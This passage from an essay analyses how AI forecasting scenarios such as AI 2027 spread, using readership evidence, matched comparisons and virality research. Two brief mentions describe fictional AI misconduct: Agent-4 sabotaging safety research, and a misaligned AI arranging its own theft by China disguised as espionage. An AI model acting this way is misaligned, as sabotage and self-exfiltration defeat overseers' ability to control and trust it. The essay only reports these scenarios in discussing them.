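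| The first part of Patel's interview, with subtitles | Bilibili, a video site | 844 | The section on the race with China was missing |
| A video walkthrough | Bilibili | 105 | Mostly kept |
| "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article" | Juejin, a site for programmers | 24 | Kept |

Only the Zhihu discussion had a sizeable known audience. Several users objected to China's role as the villain, and one asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when so many of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Others called the scenario semi-science fiction or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. A blogger on Tencent News kept the line about China waking up in 2026 and joked that the country had woken up ahead of schedule.

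Writers probably censored themselves to avoid losing their accounts, though editors or officials could also have asked for the cuts. The Chinese government had not blocked ai-2027.com, even though the scenario includes a coup and a democratic revolution in China, possibly because the audiences were small. Chinese censors worry most about material that could mobilise many people.

Most of the writers seem to have worked from the English text or from each other. The only full Chinese translation that turned up in those first weeks was credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 model and had 105 views. Several articles, like Xinzhiyuan's, said the report was 76 pages long, but it has 71.

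### Memes, bets and rival scenarios

*AI 2027* also spread as a joke. Somebody made fun of the website's panel of forecasts by putting a dancing anime girl in front of it, which was funny only to people who recognised the panel. A San Francisco bar played the meme at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour". The AI Futures Project wrote that this was exactly what it had been aiming for, and that attention from academics and policymakers was "just icing on the cake".

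The AI Futures Project had more serious ways of getting people to respond. On the scenario's front page, it encouraged critics to state their disagreements publicly so that everyone could see years later who had been right. It also offered the bets, the prizes for corrections and rival scenarios, and the tabletop exercises, which it continued to offer to people in AI policy after the launch.

Most of the bets people offered the team amounted to a wager on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The team said it could take only so many of those before it got boring, and asked instead for conditional bets on what would follow an explosion. The project's blog called the 8-to-1 odds of the bet with Kulveit "criminal" and said the team was practically giving money away to him, even though it stood to win eight times as much as it could lose. One reader commenting under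 Manuel's repost of the scenario offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

A writer named Yitzi produced the first rival scenario within weeks. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests slow AI down, delaying the intelligence explosion into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project was delighted that someone had used its work this way, and agreed that the story was possible. Steven Veld later wrote another scenario, in which a misaligned AI arranges its own theft by China and makes the theft look like ordinary espionage.

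One of the best replies was a short one from Wei Dai, a computer scientist, who asked why Agent-4 would let the company lock it out of its shared memory without resisting after it was caught sabotaging safety research. Kokotajlo called this a good objection, which he had considered before publication. He had left the story unchanged because the AI might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or might not find out about the decision in time.

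Peter Johnson, who posted on Reddit as Mambo-12345, found a flaw in the timelines model before titotal did. The model assumed that progress would speed up so sharply that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The team replied that the trend wasn't meant to apply to sloths, but admitted that its implementation was quick and dirty. Lifland told AXRP that Johnson's comments led him to notice problems in the model. Johnson's criticism did more to improve the forecast than the 575 comments under one video recap. The team tried to read some of those comments, then decided not to answer.

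### What Vance said

Vance briefly told Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Douthat replied that anyone who had read it had got the gist, then asked whether the American government could act in such a scenario.

Vance almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, though he didn't name it, and that exchange doesn't show whether he found it convincing. People overstated his claim as they repeated it, and a commenter on Habryka's appeal eventually compared the scenario's value to what a political campaign would pay for the vice president to read a document and speak well of it publicly.

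A reader like Vance matters because a vice president can raise a subject in meetings where people make decisions, and may become president. Officials and journalists who hear that he has read something also have a reason to read it. 80,000 Hours mentioned him when it introduced its video, and Habryka mentioned him when asking for donations, so his one sentence helped promote the scenario whatever he thought of it.

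Abramovitch and Chen's formula illustrates how much weight people give such readers. They suggest that a minute of the American president's attention might be worth as much as a billion minutes of an average person's. If a vice president's were worth only 1 percent of that, nine minutes of Vance's reading would outweigh all the time people spent watching Floyd's video by December. This result depends entirely on an invented weight, but it explains why an organisation might prefer one sentence from Vance to another million views.

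Under the formula, a message can also have negative value if it pushes people in the wrong direction, and a powerful reader would multiply the harm. The blogger SE Gyges, in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, argued that people broadly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI, and gave Vance's interview as an example. Some commenters on Floyd's video also disliked its emphasis on the United States against China. If Vance did draw that lesson, he could have concluded that America should speed up.

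There is no public evidence that reading *AI 2027* changed any decision Vance made. Habryka says he knows that many federal officials, advisers and analysts have read and engaged with the scenario, but he doesn't name them or point to anything they did as a result.

### Readers of *Situational Awareness*

The best-known person to share *Situational Awareness* was Ivanka Trump, who praised it on social media. She held no office, and nobody has shown that she recommended it to her father. Fortune also reported that policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around, but it didn't name any of them.

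Its effect on investors is easier to see. Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor, found the essay provocative, invested his own money in Aschenbrenner's fund and became an adviser to it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025 and technology shares fell, a major fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst told colleagues, "Leopold says it's fine." The story supports Duncan's case for a fund he has a stake in, so it deserves some caution. Still, it describes a decision more specifically than anything known about the essay's readers in government.

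Scott Aaronson called Aschenbrenner's essay one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read, but he worried that people in Washington who already wanted to build AI as fast as possible could cite it to argue that America had to beat China whatever the consequences, even if Aschenbrenner didn't believe that himself. A former strategist in the effective altruism community told Fortune that many people there were annoyed with Aschenbrenner for promoting a race narrative that could become self-fulfilling.

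### The authors' verdict

Lifland was disappointed by the shortage of strong replies and rival scenarios, but he told AXRP that the response was mostly positive, including from people who thought the forecast was wrong but worth reading. He thinks people who entered AI safety because of *AI 2027* probably understand what could go wrong better than they otherwise would have, though he didn't say how many there are. 80,000 Hours gained about 197,000 subscribers from Floyd's video, but it lacks good data on who they are or whether they have changed what they do, and its team is still unsure what it wants viewers to do.

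Habryka guesses that the consequences have been good, though he wrote that this is "certainly not obvious". He thinks the scenario's timelines are too short and disagrees with parts of the research. He still expects the future to look more like *AI 2027* than like any other story he has read, and thinks the scenario has made governments and the public noticeably more likely to take powerful AI seriously.

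## Widely read documents compared with similar ones that were not

*AI 2027* had a custom website, a striking graph, a plot, well-known supporters and a newspaper article on launch day, so its success alone can't show which of these mattered. A matched comparison helps by pairing a widely read document with a similar one that reached fewer people. If both had their own website, for example, a website wasn't enough to make a document spread, though it may have helped. If only the widely read document had one, the website is a possible explanation, along with every other difference between the two.

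Organisations rarely publish visitor numbers for pages that few people visited. For most of the less successful documents below, the main evidence of low reach is the lack of any sign of high reach, which is weaker evidence than a visitor count.

### Kokotajlo's scenarios of 2021 and 2025

Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" described the next few years of AI one year at a time. He had meant to continue to AGI and beyond, but he wrote in his introduction to *AI 2027* that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. The older scenario therefore ends before the most dramatic part of the story, while *AI 2027* continues until most of humanity has either died or narrowly escaped.

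The two scenarios share an author, and each has a year in its title and a story arranged by date. Both were unusually detailed. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that someone who read the 2021 post without checking its date could have mistaken it for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the years since. That accuracy can't have attracted many readers at first, because nobody could check the predictions until the dates had passed.

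Kokotajlo called "What 2026 Looks Like" his most popular blog post, but LessWrong displays votes rather than views, so the size of its audience is unknown. It may have reached a few influential people. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team a year later, and Alexander implies that the post was part of the reason. Kokotajlo couldn't speculate freely in public while at OpenAI, so he couldn't publish the sequel until he left.

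Kokotajlo's 2021 story also dated its events and had a year in its title, but evidently that was not enough to reach millions of people. Almost any other feature of *AI 2027* could explain the difference. Kokotajlo had four co-authors, one of them a famous blogger, and around $750,000 to spend across two organisations. He also had a designed website and a newspaper article, and the New York Times had already reported his departure from OpenAI.

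The audience had also changed, which may be the largest difference, though it had nothing to do with the document itself. When the older post came out, ChatGPT was more than a year away and few people outside the field had used a language model, so a scenario about chatbots would have seemed remote to most of them, however good the website was.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the first scenario helped the second. Alexander used the accuracy of "What 2026 Looks Like" to persuade people to read *AI 2027*, and the older post may have helped Kokotajlo get the job that later made him newsworthy. An author who copied the format, website and launch of *AI 2027* would still lack a forecast from four years earlier that had turned out well.

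### The same team a year later

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a closer match to *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and Dean worked on both scenarios, and Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt joined them for the second. The team again made a custom site with a year in its address, a PDF, an audio version and a large preview image for social media. Axios ran the exclusive as a *First look*. A new link in the *AI 2027* site's menu probably also brought in some of that site's visitors.

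Alexander wrote a launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He had contributed some of the scenario's text, though less than for *AI 2027*, and the team decided not to list him as a co-author, partly so that he could discuss it freely without causing them trouble. He also said that publishing it the week after America's 250th birthday was a coincidence, since the date had slipped and then moved forward again.

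There seems to be no public visitor count for ai-2040.com, so the claim that it reached fewer people than *AI 2027* rests on indirect evidence. The launch post by Kokotajlo and colleagues got 200 likes, the most for any post on the AI Futures Project's blog since the end of 2025. But a technical update to the team's forecasting model had received 188, so likes are probably a poor measure of how many people the site reached beyond the blog's regular readers.

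Scores on specialist forums are even less helpful. Toby Tremlett opened a thread about *AI 2040* on the Effective Altruism Forum the day after the launch, when he had read only a little of it. The thread scored 11 and received three comments. The Foresight Institute's announcement of AI Pathways scored 44 on the same forum, but this does not mean that AI Pathways had four times as many readers.

The scenario started an argument among people who follow AI closely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes dozens of them, including the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin, the journalist Timothy B. Lee and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Someone also turned the scenario into an unofficial visual novel. Within a week, Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, told an audience interested in economic growth that the economic argument was weak even for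 someone who accepted the technological one.

*AI 2040* probably had fewer visitors in its first weeks than *AI 2027*, since the team quickly publicised the earlier scenario's million visitors and would probably have announced a similar figure again. It also has no known equivalent of Floyd's video. But that video came out three months after *AI 2027*, and most of the older site's visitors in 2025 arrived after the first few weeks, so early traffic is weak evidence of eventual readership. Kokotajlo's interviews with Steven Bartlett and Joe Rogan also gave him access to far larger audiences than Patel's, though it is unknown how many of those listeners opened the scenario.

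If *AI 2040* did reach fewer people than *AI 2027*, the team, the custom site, the year in the title and the exclusive can't easily explain the difference, because *AI 2027* had all of them or something similar. The remaining possible explanations are that *AI 2040* differed in content and format, and that it followed a famous scenario by the same team.

The *AI 2027* site described its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation", while the *AI 2040* site calls the new one primarily a recommendation. Mowshowitz expected most people who encountered *AI 2040* to know only a few sentences about it: slow AI down, make a deal with China, monitor the world's computing power, and let each side destroy the other's computing power if the deal fails. They would also know that everything would still happen extremely fast. *AI 2027* can be summarized as a prediction that AI will kill almost everyone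 by 2030, which can shock a person who has never thought about AI. Axios summarized the new plan as "Slow everything down", which is a position in a policy debate where many people had already taken a side.

In an exchange in Mowshowitz's round-up, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asked whether the best plan was still to pause and let researchers work out what to do. Larsen replied that the team recommended moving quickly to AI as capable as top human experts and only then pausing, and asked whether Tabarrok had read the scenario. Tabarrok answered that the scenario's first recommendation was to "Buy Time". He had a point about the heading, but the disagreement could have taken place without the scenario.

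A recommendation is also harder to report as news. The team recommends adopting Plan A but considers what happens afterwards a prediction. Alexander explained that America makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country behaves as it realistically would. Richard Ngo, who had helped to critique drafts, complained that it was hard to tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism, and Mowshowitz found that many readers had the same difficulty. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and a future its own authors don't expect makes a weak headline. Kokotajlo told Axios that the plan was worth recommending even if "your audience is probably not going to listen".

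**Hope.** The scenario is about avoiding disaster, which removed a common complaint about *AI 2027*, that it offered no practical way forward. Some readers loved it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called it the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, although he doubted that the plan would work as written. The scenario's opening still warns that the current race leads to extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if Plan A goes ahead.

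The publicity suggests that hope was harder to promote than danger, since the summary of Bartlett's interview put the risk of extinction ahead of the new scenario. Some of the good news was also hard to believe. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, the economy is roughly doubling every year, 8 percent of Americans have paid work, and the government pays each citizen a dividend that reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he wasn't sure where to start. Mowshowitz thought it would probably have spread better with slower growth, but that the authors were right to say what they expected.

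Ngo similarly suggested removing the dates, because people would fixate on 2040. Mowshowitz replied that critics would have mocked the team for leaving the dates out. The year 2040 is less alarming in a title than 2027 was in April 2025, when 2027 was less than two years away.

**Length and supplements.** According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, the scenario has 90 pages, about a quarter more than the 71 of *AI 2027*. It also has 17 supplementary pages, including the frequently asked questions, on subjects from covert AI projects to the government of outer space. The extra material probably made little difference. *AI 2027* was already far too long for the typical visitor, who left within minutes, and the supplements are optional. The new site also has a summary.

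**Advice to use a computer.** The launch post told readers that the scenario worked on a phone but was "significantly better on a normal computer". Unless the new site was much worse on a phone, this advice is a poor explanation for any difference in readership between the scenario and *AI 2027*. The advice could have lost the site some visitors, since people often forget links they save for later. But it was in a blog post, so anyone who followed a link from X straight to the site would have missed it. Kokotajlo had also steered people towards the *AI 2027* website for its moving panel.

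**An official audience.** The team tried to make the scenario respectable. It moved a discussion of how to auction galaxies out of the main text because it might unsettle policymakers in Washington. Colleagues also removed the phrase "Golden Path", Alexander's name for the plan in a draft. These edits may have removed some of the scenario's most quotable material without making it ordinary enough for officials. A forum user called huw, who thought much of it too "out there" to persuade politicians, asked whom such documents were for. Tremlett guessed that politicians' staff read them, and that writing them makes the authors more likely to be asked for advice. Kokotajlo did testify to a Senate subcommittee that September, but by then he was well known for several other reasons.

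Novelty is the simplest remaining explanation. In April 2025 a book-length AI scenario with its own website was unusual, but by July 2026 journalists had covered several, including one from the same team. No other document here followed a widely read scenario by the same team, so the effect of lost novelty can't be separated from the effects of the hopeful subject and the recommendation.

### One author's two warnings to Europe

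Daan Juijn, an AI researcher, co-wrote both European documents in this comparison. In July 2025 he was at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, when it published five scenarios for the future of AI. By June 2026 he was research director at another think tank, the Arq Foundation, and had co-written *Europe 2031* with seven others. Both texts were free to read online and warned European policymakers that AI was moving faster than their institutions. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the 2025 scenarios, and *AI 2027* inspired *Europe 2031*.

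The earlier project used a more systematic method. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe consulting experts and using morphological analysis, which works through combinations of uncertain factors. The five scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one organisation or several control the most advanced systems. Each scenario has two endings.

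The scenarios are dramatic. In Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, terrorists release an engineered virus at an airport, and in one ending bird-sized drones assassinate politicians and company leaders within a day. 220 million people are left by 2196, living comfortably in zones an AI has set aside for them. The events have dates, and an invented company called FrontierAI plays much the same part as OpenBrain.

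To find any of this, readers have to get past the page's five opening takeaways about resilience and an explanation of how the scenarios were chosen, then click on cards. Each scenario comes with a list of assumptions. The characters are companies, governments, AI systems, and unnamed chief executives and presidents.

*Europe 2031* (2026) starts with Caroline, a European Commission official, gripping a sink in Washington and waiting for her hands to stop shaking. The 18,000-word story follows her and one other main character from January 2025 to March 2031, with an epilogue set in 2034. In the acknowledgements, the authors credit the writer Tom Chivers with turning "a dry scenario into an engaging story". Juijn told Science|Business that they wanted to engage people emotionally (*Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, 2026).

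The launches also differed. The Centre for Future Generations issued a press release, *‘Business-as-Usual’ AI future is Impossible, Warns New Scenario Analysis* (2025), which also went out on a commercial newswire. Its pitch, "critical insights for navigating an uncertain landscape", could describe almost any think-tank report. *Europe 2031* credits Katy Sexton's media outreach as instrumental in reaching its intended audiences.

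*Europe 2031* doesn't seem to have been expensive to produce. Most of the authors worked on it in their free time, and the Arq Foundation paid limited sums for the website and professional translation. Judith Dada, an investor and co-author, describes spending months of evenings and weekends on it in dadalogue's *Europe 2031*. The others had found her through her posts on X, when she was already planning a similar piece.

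Neither project has a public visitor count. *Europe 2031* clearly had better press coverage. According to the Guardian, as reported by Pearl, members of the European Parliament had read it, it fed a "feverish discussion" about technological independence around the G7 talks, and it informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany. Nothing comparable is known about the earlier scenarios. But they were designed to help officials test policies against several futures, and a civil servant who used them in a workshop would have had no reason to tell a journalist, so they may have had more influence than is publicly known.

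*Europe 2031* may have spread because of its timing rather than its main character, Caroline. It came out on 11 June 2026, a week after the European Commission proposed measures to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Anthropic had also recently restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which gave Europeans a real example of powerful AI that they didn't control. A report about European dependence would have been topical that week even without a main character.

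The earlier scenarios didn't have terrible timing, though. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4, a major new model, within a day of their publication on 10 July 2025. 80,000 Hours had released its *AI 2027* video the day before, which went on to get millions of views. Stories about the future of AI evidently had an audience that summer, at least on YouTube.

The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) could have helped separate the effect of timing from that of telling a single story. It came out four days after *Europe 2031* but, like the older think-tank project, offers five scenarios in a report for policymakers. If few people read it, timing would look less important and the single story more important. But its readership is unknown too, and a British government report doesn't have quite the same audience as *Europe 2031*.

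*Europe 2031* also differs in having one conclusion, which gives people something to support or attack. It argues that Europe should spend at a scale it has never attempted in peacetime, concentrate on areas such as energy, chips and robotics, and let American cloud companies build data centres in return for guarantees. In *What Europe 2031 gets wrong*, von Thun objected that the story neglects Europe's power to restrict access to its market. He cited a calculation that AI companies confined to the United States would need to earn an average of $2,400 a month from each of 70 million white-collar workers. A report with ten endings is harder to rebut because its authors can point to another ending.

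Juijn worked on both projects, so a lack of expertise probably does not explain the first one's lower profile. The first project also had dates, an invented company and a frightening ending, so those features were not enough to attract a wide readership. The second project's single story, political demand, media outreach and timing are all plausible explanations, and they may have reinforced one another. A journalist covering the Commission's proposals in June 2026 would have found Caroline useful, but might not have looked for her in a quieter month.

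### Well-known contributors and a prize

In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, published AI Pathways, which describes two possible futures up to 2035. In the "Tool AI" pathway, people get many of the hoped-for benefits of AGI from powerful systems that assist them but rarely act on their own. In the "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) pathway, people spread technology widely and prioritise defences.

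AI Pathways had several features that people credit for the success of *AI 2027*. It had its own website and two detailed scenarios with timelines. The writers, Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, drew on interviews and feedback from 26 named contributors, including Buterin, the economist Anton Korinek and researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in each scenario, and offered $5,000 for the eight best commenters.

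The only known measures of its reach are small. The announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum had a score of 44 and four comments, two of them from the project's own side. The other two were detailed and constructive. One pointed out that container farms with artificial light waste a lot of energy, and that batteries were still too expensive to store several days' electricity. Such feedback is useful to someone writing a scenario, but very few people gave it. The website may have had many more visitors than the forum post, though there is no sign of that in the press.

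The contributors' fame may have done little to spread the scenarios, because contributing to a project is different from promoting it. Famous names in a list of acknowledgements reassure people who have already found the page but attract few new readers. The announcement also warned that the scenarios were not endorsements or official positions of anyone listed. By contrast, several early readers of *AI 2027* publicised it themselves.

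The prize had a similar limit. It rewarded thoughtful comments on a forecasting site, so it mainly gave people who were already interested a reason to say more. The AI Futures Project's own prizes had also produced less good work than Lifland had hoped.

The biggest difference was in what the two documents claimed. *AI 2027* made a prediction that many people found terrifying or ridiculous, and either reaction is a reason to send it to a friend. *AI Pathways* described two pleasant futures that were possible under certain conditions, each with its own trade-offs, and on LessWrong the Foresight Institute called them "not predictions or endorsements". This was reasonable, since the institute wanted to widen the range of futures people considered, but it gave readers little to argue about. The names of the pathways didn't help outsiders either, because few people know what d/acc means.

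AI Pathways shows that a document can have a website, impressive contributors and a cash prize and still attract little public attention. The comparison doesn't show whether the missing threat was the reason, because AI Pathways also lacked a newspaper article, a long podcast on launch day and a writer as popular as Alexander.

### Features of all nine documents

Of the nine documents in the table, the first five reached a wide or influential audience, the reach of *AI 2040* is unclear, and there is no sign that the last three spread far beyond specialists. "Early press access" means that a journalist or podcaster had the text or its main arguments before publication. A model release counts as recent if it came within the two weeks before the document's publication.

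| Document | Custom site | Chart used to promote it | Year in title | Story | Main threat | Known author | Early press access | Recent model release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Yes | Yes | No | No | Superintelligence, China | In AI | Podcast | No |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extinction | Yes | Newspaper, podcast | Yes |
| "Something Big Is Happening" | No | None known | No | No | Job losses | In AI | None known | Yes |
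| "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" | No | None known | Yes | Yes | Economic crisis | In finance | None known | Borderline |
| *Europe 2031* | Yes | None known | Yes | Yes | Europe's decline | Not widely | None known | Not counted |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Yes | A diagram | Yes | Yes | Extinction, avoided | Yes | Axios | Not counted |
| "What 2026 Looks Like" | No | None known | Yes | Yes | None central | No | None known | Not counted |
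| Centre for Future Generations' scenarios | No | None known | No | Yes | In some endings | Not widely | None known | Yes |
| AI Pathways | Yes | None known | No | Partly | None central | Contributors only | None known | Not known |

Most of these features were not necessary for a document to spread. The two essays of February 2026 had no custom site and no known early press access. Shumer's also had no plot, and its title did not include a year. *Situational Awareness* was an argument rather than a story. *Europe 2031* got press coverage without a known exclusive, although its authors had professional help with the media.

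The less successful documents also had some of these features. AI Pathways had a website, "What 2026 Looks Like" had a dated story and a year in its title, and the Centre for Future Generations published within a day of a major model release. Probably none of these features is enough by itself to make a document popular.

All five widely read documents have a threat at their centre, which makes it the best candidate for a feature they all needed. The threat doesn't have to be extinction, since Shumer and Citrini wrote mainly about work and money. "What 2026 Looks Like" and AI Pathways are not built around a threat, and the Centre for Future Generations put its worst outcomes next to much better ones. The threat in *AI 2040* is what the plan prevents.

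Describing a threat is not enough to make a document spread. Specialists publish many essays about the dangers of AI every year, and Fortune observed that most of them vanish. Adding a few of those to the table would make the link between the threat column and wide readership look much weaker.

The pattern could also be a coincidence. A feature that has no effect on reach but occurs in five of the eight documents other than *AI 2040* has a 1 in 56 chance of matching the five widely read ones exactly, because there are 56 ways to choose five documents from eight. The chance that at least one feature matches is about 13 percent with eight independent features of this kind and 30 percent with twenty. Someone who has seen which documents succeeded can easily think of twenty features. Deciding whether a threat is "central" also takes judgement, and a person who already knows the results may judge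 generously.

Many of the features occur together for practical reasons. Authors who can raise money for a custom site can often get a newspaper interview too, and both are easier for well-known authors. *AI 2027* had every feature in the table, so readers can't tell from its success which ones helped it spread. Even a much longer list of documents wouldn't solve this problem unless some authors had, for example, a good website but no connections.

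The most important missing cases are documents that failed completely. Records of the three less successful documents here are easy to find because they have institutions or a now-famous author behind them. A scenario posted on a personal blog in 2025, with a chart, a frightening ending and very few readers, would be a better test of how much those features help a document spread. To find such cases, a researcher would have to list every AI scenario published over a year or two before checking how many people read each one.

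## How much of the spread was chance

Even a complete list of AI scenarios would show only one outcome for each. Nobody can release *AI 2027* again under the same conditions to see whether it would still reach millions of people. Researchers have run that kind of test with songs and pictures, though, and have measured how posts spread on Twitter (now X). Their results suggest that a good launch improves a document's odds, but that luck plays a large part in which of several promising documents becomes famous.

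### The same songs in eight worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, most of them under 25, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where visitors also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. They listed the songs in random order the first time and by number of downloads, highest first, the second time.

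The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who chose without seeing the counts. The gap between the hits and the other songs was wider in all eight worlds than in that group. A song's success also varied more from world to world, especially when popular songs were at the top of the page. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere.

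The same song could do well in one world of Salganik and colleagues' experiment and poorly in another. Two equally good AI scenarios can likewise have very different readerships without any feature of the text or launch causing the difference, which is a problem for any matched comparison of AI documents. The experiment is not a close match, since listening to a song takes a few minutes and reading a scenario can take hours. But Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where critics, advertising and the media also affect what people choose.

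*Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (Epstein, Groh and colleagues, 2021) reports similar results for AI-generated pictures of imaginary animals, made by blending real ones. Visitors voted for their favourites in 16 separate worlds, and success was again more unequal and less predictable where they could see other people's votes.

Epstein and colleagues also describe work that limits the original result. One team found no effect of social influence when people had only ten songs to choose from and enough time to try them all. Two other teams found that a song or article's position on the page mattered more than its popularity count. Another analysis of the song data found that the counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

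Few people have time to read every AI scenario, so they have good reason to pick one that others are talking about. But if scenarios work like the songs, popularity brings people to a scenario's website without making them stay or agree with it. The short average visit to *AI 2027* is consistent with that.

### How two equal essays end up far apart

Cumulative advantage means that popular things attract more attention because they are already popular, whatever their merits. Suppose two equally good essays, A and B, have one reader each, and each new reader picks an essay with a probability equal to its current share of the readers. If the first three newcomers happen to pick A, the odds change like this:

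| New readers so far | Readers of A | Readers of B | Chance that the next reader picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

The chance of this run is one in four (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4), and B has the same chance of a run like it. Nothing in the process tends to undo the lead, so on average A will keep 80 percent of the readers. Counting from the start, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely by the time the essays have 100 readers between them. The chance that one essay has at least three times as many readers as the other is therefore about even. If the newcomers had ignored one another and tossed coins, the chance of a gap that large would be less than one in a million. Yet anyone who saw only the final reader counts would probably attribute the gap to the winning essay's title or opening paragraph.

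Real people don't copy each other so mechanically. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had 1,008 people in 128 separate markets choose small black-and-white pictures and alter them. In half of the markets, people could see how often others had chosen each picture. The researchers estimated that about half of people's choices depended on the pictures themselves. Showing the counts raised inequality from 0.61 to 0.69 on the Gini scale, where 0 means all pictures do equally well and 1 means a single picture gets all the choices. Most of the inequality therefore arose without popularity counts, though each picture was available for only 12 turns, so a lead had little time to grow.

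People who saw the counts also made more cautious changes and were more likely to extend a feature the picture already had. Writers who now give a scenario its own website and put a year in the title may be building on *AI 2027* in a similar way. If so, the format has spread because *AI 2027* was famous, and we can't infer from its spread which features of *AI 2027* worked.

### Broadcasts and long chains

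People usually take "went viral" to mean that each person passed something to a few friends, who passed it on in turn. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) examined how often popular items spread that way. It traced about a billion cases in which somebody posted a link to a news story, video, picture or petition on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012, and worked out where each later poster had probably seen it. Only about one case in 4,000 reached 100 posts.

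For each of those, they calculated the average number of steps between any two people who had posted the item. If 100 people all copy one celebrity, almost every pair is two steps apart, and the average is just under 2. If 101 people pass the item along in single file, the average is 34. For the largest videos and pictures, with at least 10,000 posts, the median was below 3, so these spread mainly through a few accounts with huge audiences. Petitions had medians between 7 and 8, and the largest news stories just under 8. An item's popularity was a poor guide to the length of its chains, with a correlation of 0.2 for news and close to zero for everything else.

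Most chains of sharing die out almost at once, so an author can't count on a small group of enthusiastic readers to reach millions. This is a good reason to launch with a host who has a large audience. The evidence is weaker for AI scenarios than for videos, because a scenario is more like a news story or petition, and those had longer chains than videos did.

The largest audience may also come through someone the author never approached. Floyd's video reached the largest known audience for the story of *AI 2027*, ahead of Patel's interview. In 2011, Twitter mainly showed people posts from accounts they followed. X and YouTube now recommend many posts and videos from strangers, so a platform can give an unknown author the kind of audience that once required a celebrity's help.

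### Predicting a post's success

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, asked how well anyone could predict a tweet's number of retweets before it was posted. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to any of 100 popular English-language websites, then trained statistical models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week.

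| Information in the model | Share of the variation in retweets it explained |
|---|---|
| Content, including how earlier tweets of the same link had done | Less than 5% |
| Basic facts about the account, such as its number of followers | Nearly 20% |
| The account's past success as well | 42% |
| The same, for tweets with complete data | 48% |

Luck accounts for only part of the unexplained 52 percent. The models used crude content measures, such as the topic, website and time of day, and didn't measure how well an article was written. To estimate the role of pure chance, Martin and colleagues simulated billions of cascades on an artificial network where they knew exactly how catchy each item was and who had posted it first. When all items were equally catchy, this knowledge explained about 93 percent of the variation in their reach. When catchiness varied by just 15 percent, it explained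 only 60 percent, because catchier items spread further and more erratically. The remaining variation depended on who happened to pass the item on.

An author's existing audience therefore seems to be the best single guide to a post's reach, and Alexander and Shumer both had one. Coxon, whose warning was a first post, is an exception. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier model whose predictions were very accurate on average but explained only about a third of the variation between individual cascades. Similarly, an author with a large following can expect to do well over many posts but can't be confident about any particular one.

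Lifland told AXRP that the response to *AI 2027* was perhaps at his 90th percentile, which is consistent with this account. Taken literally, this means he had given a response that large about a one in ten chance, so the team was lucky, but not extremely lucky. If ten teams had each launched a scenario with those odds, the chance of at least one such success would have been 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and people would have studied the one that succeeded.

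The percentile is weak evidence of luck, though. It was Lifland's own rough estimate, given more than a year after the launch. A team that had underestimated public interest in AI would have been just as surprised. Also, people who wrote forgotten documents are rarely asked how their results compared with their hopes. Floyd's video surprised 80,000 Hours much more.

### Anger, awe and bad news

Some content spreads better than other content. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011) studied 6,956 articles that appeared on the New York Times home page between 30 August and 30 November 2008. A fifth of them made the newspaper's most-emailed list. People who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated 2,566 of the articles for the emotions they provoked. The estimates below control for each article's position on the home page, its length and its author's fame, among other things.

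| One standard deviation more of | Change in the chance of making the list |
|---|---|
| Anger | +34% |
| Awe | +30% |
| Practical value | +30% |
| Interest | +25% |
| Anxiety | +21% |
| Time at the top of the home page | +20% |
| Surprise | +14% |
| Sadness | −16% |

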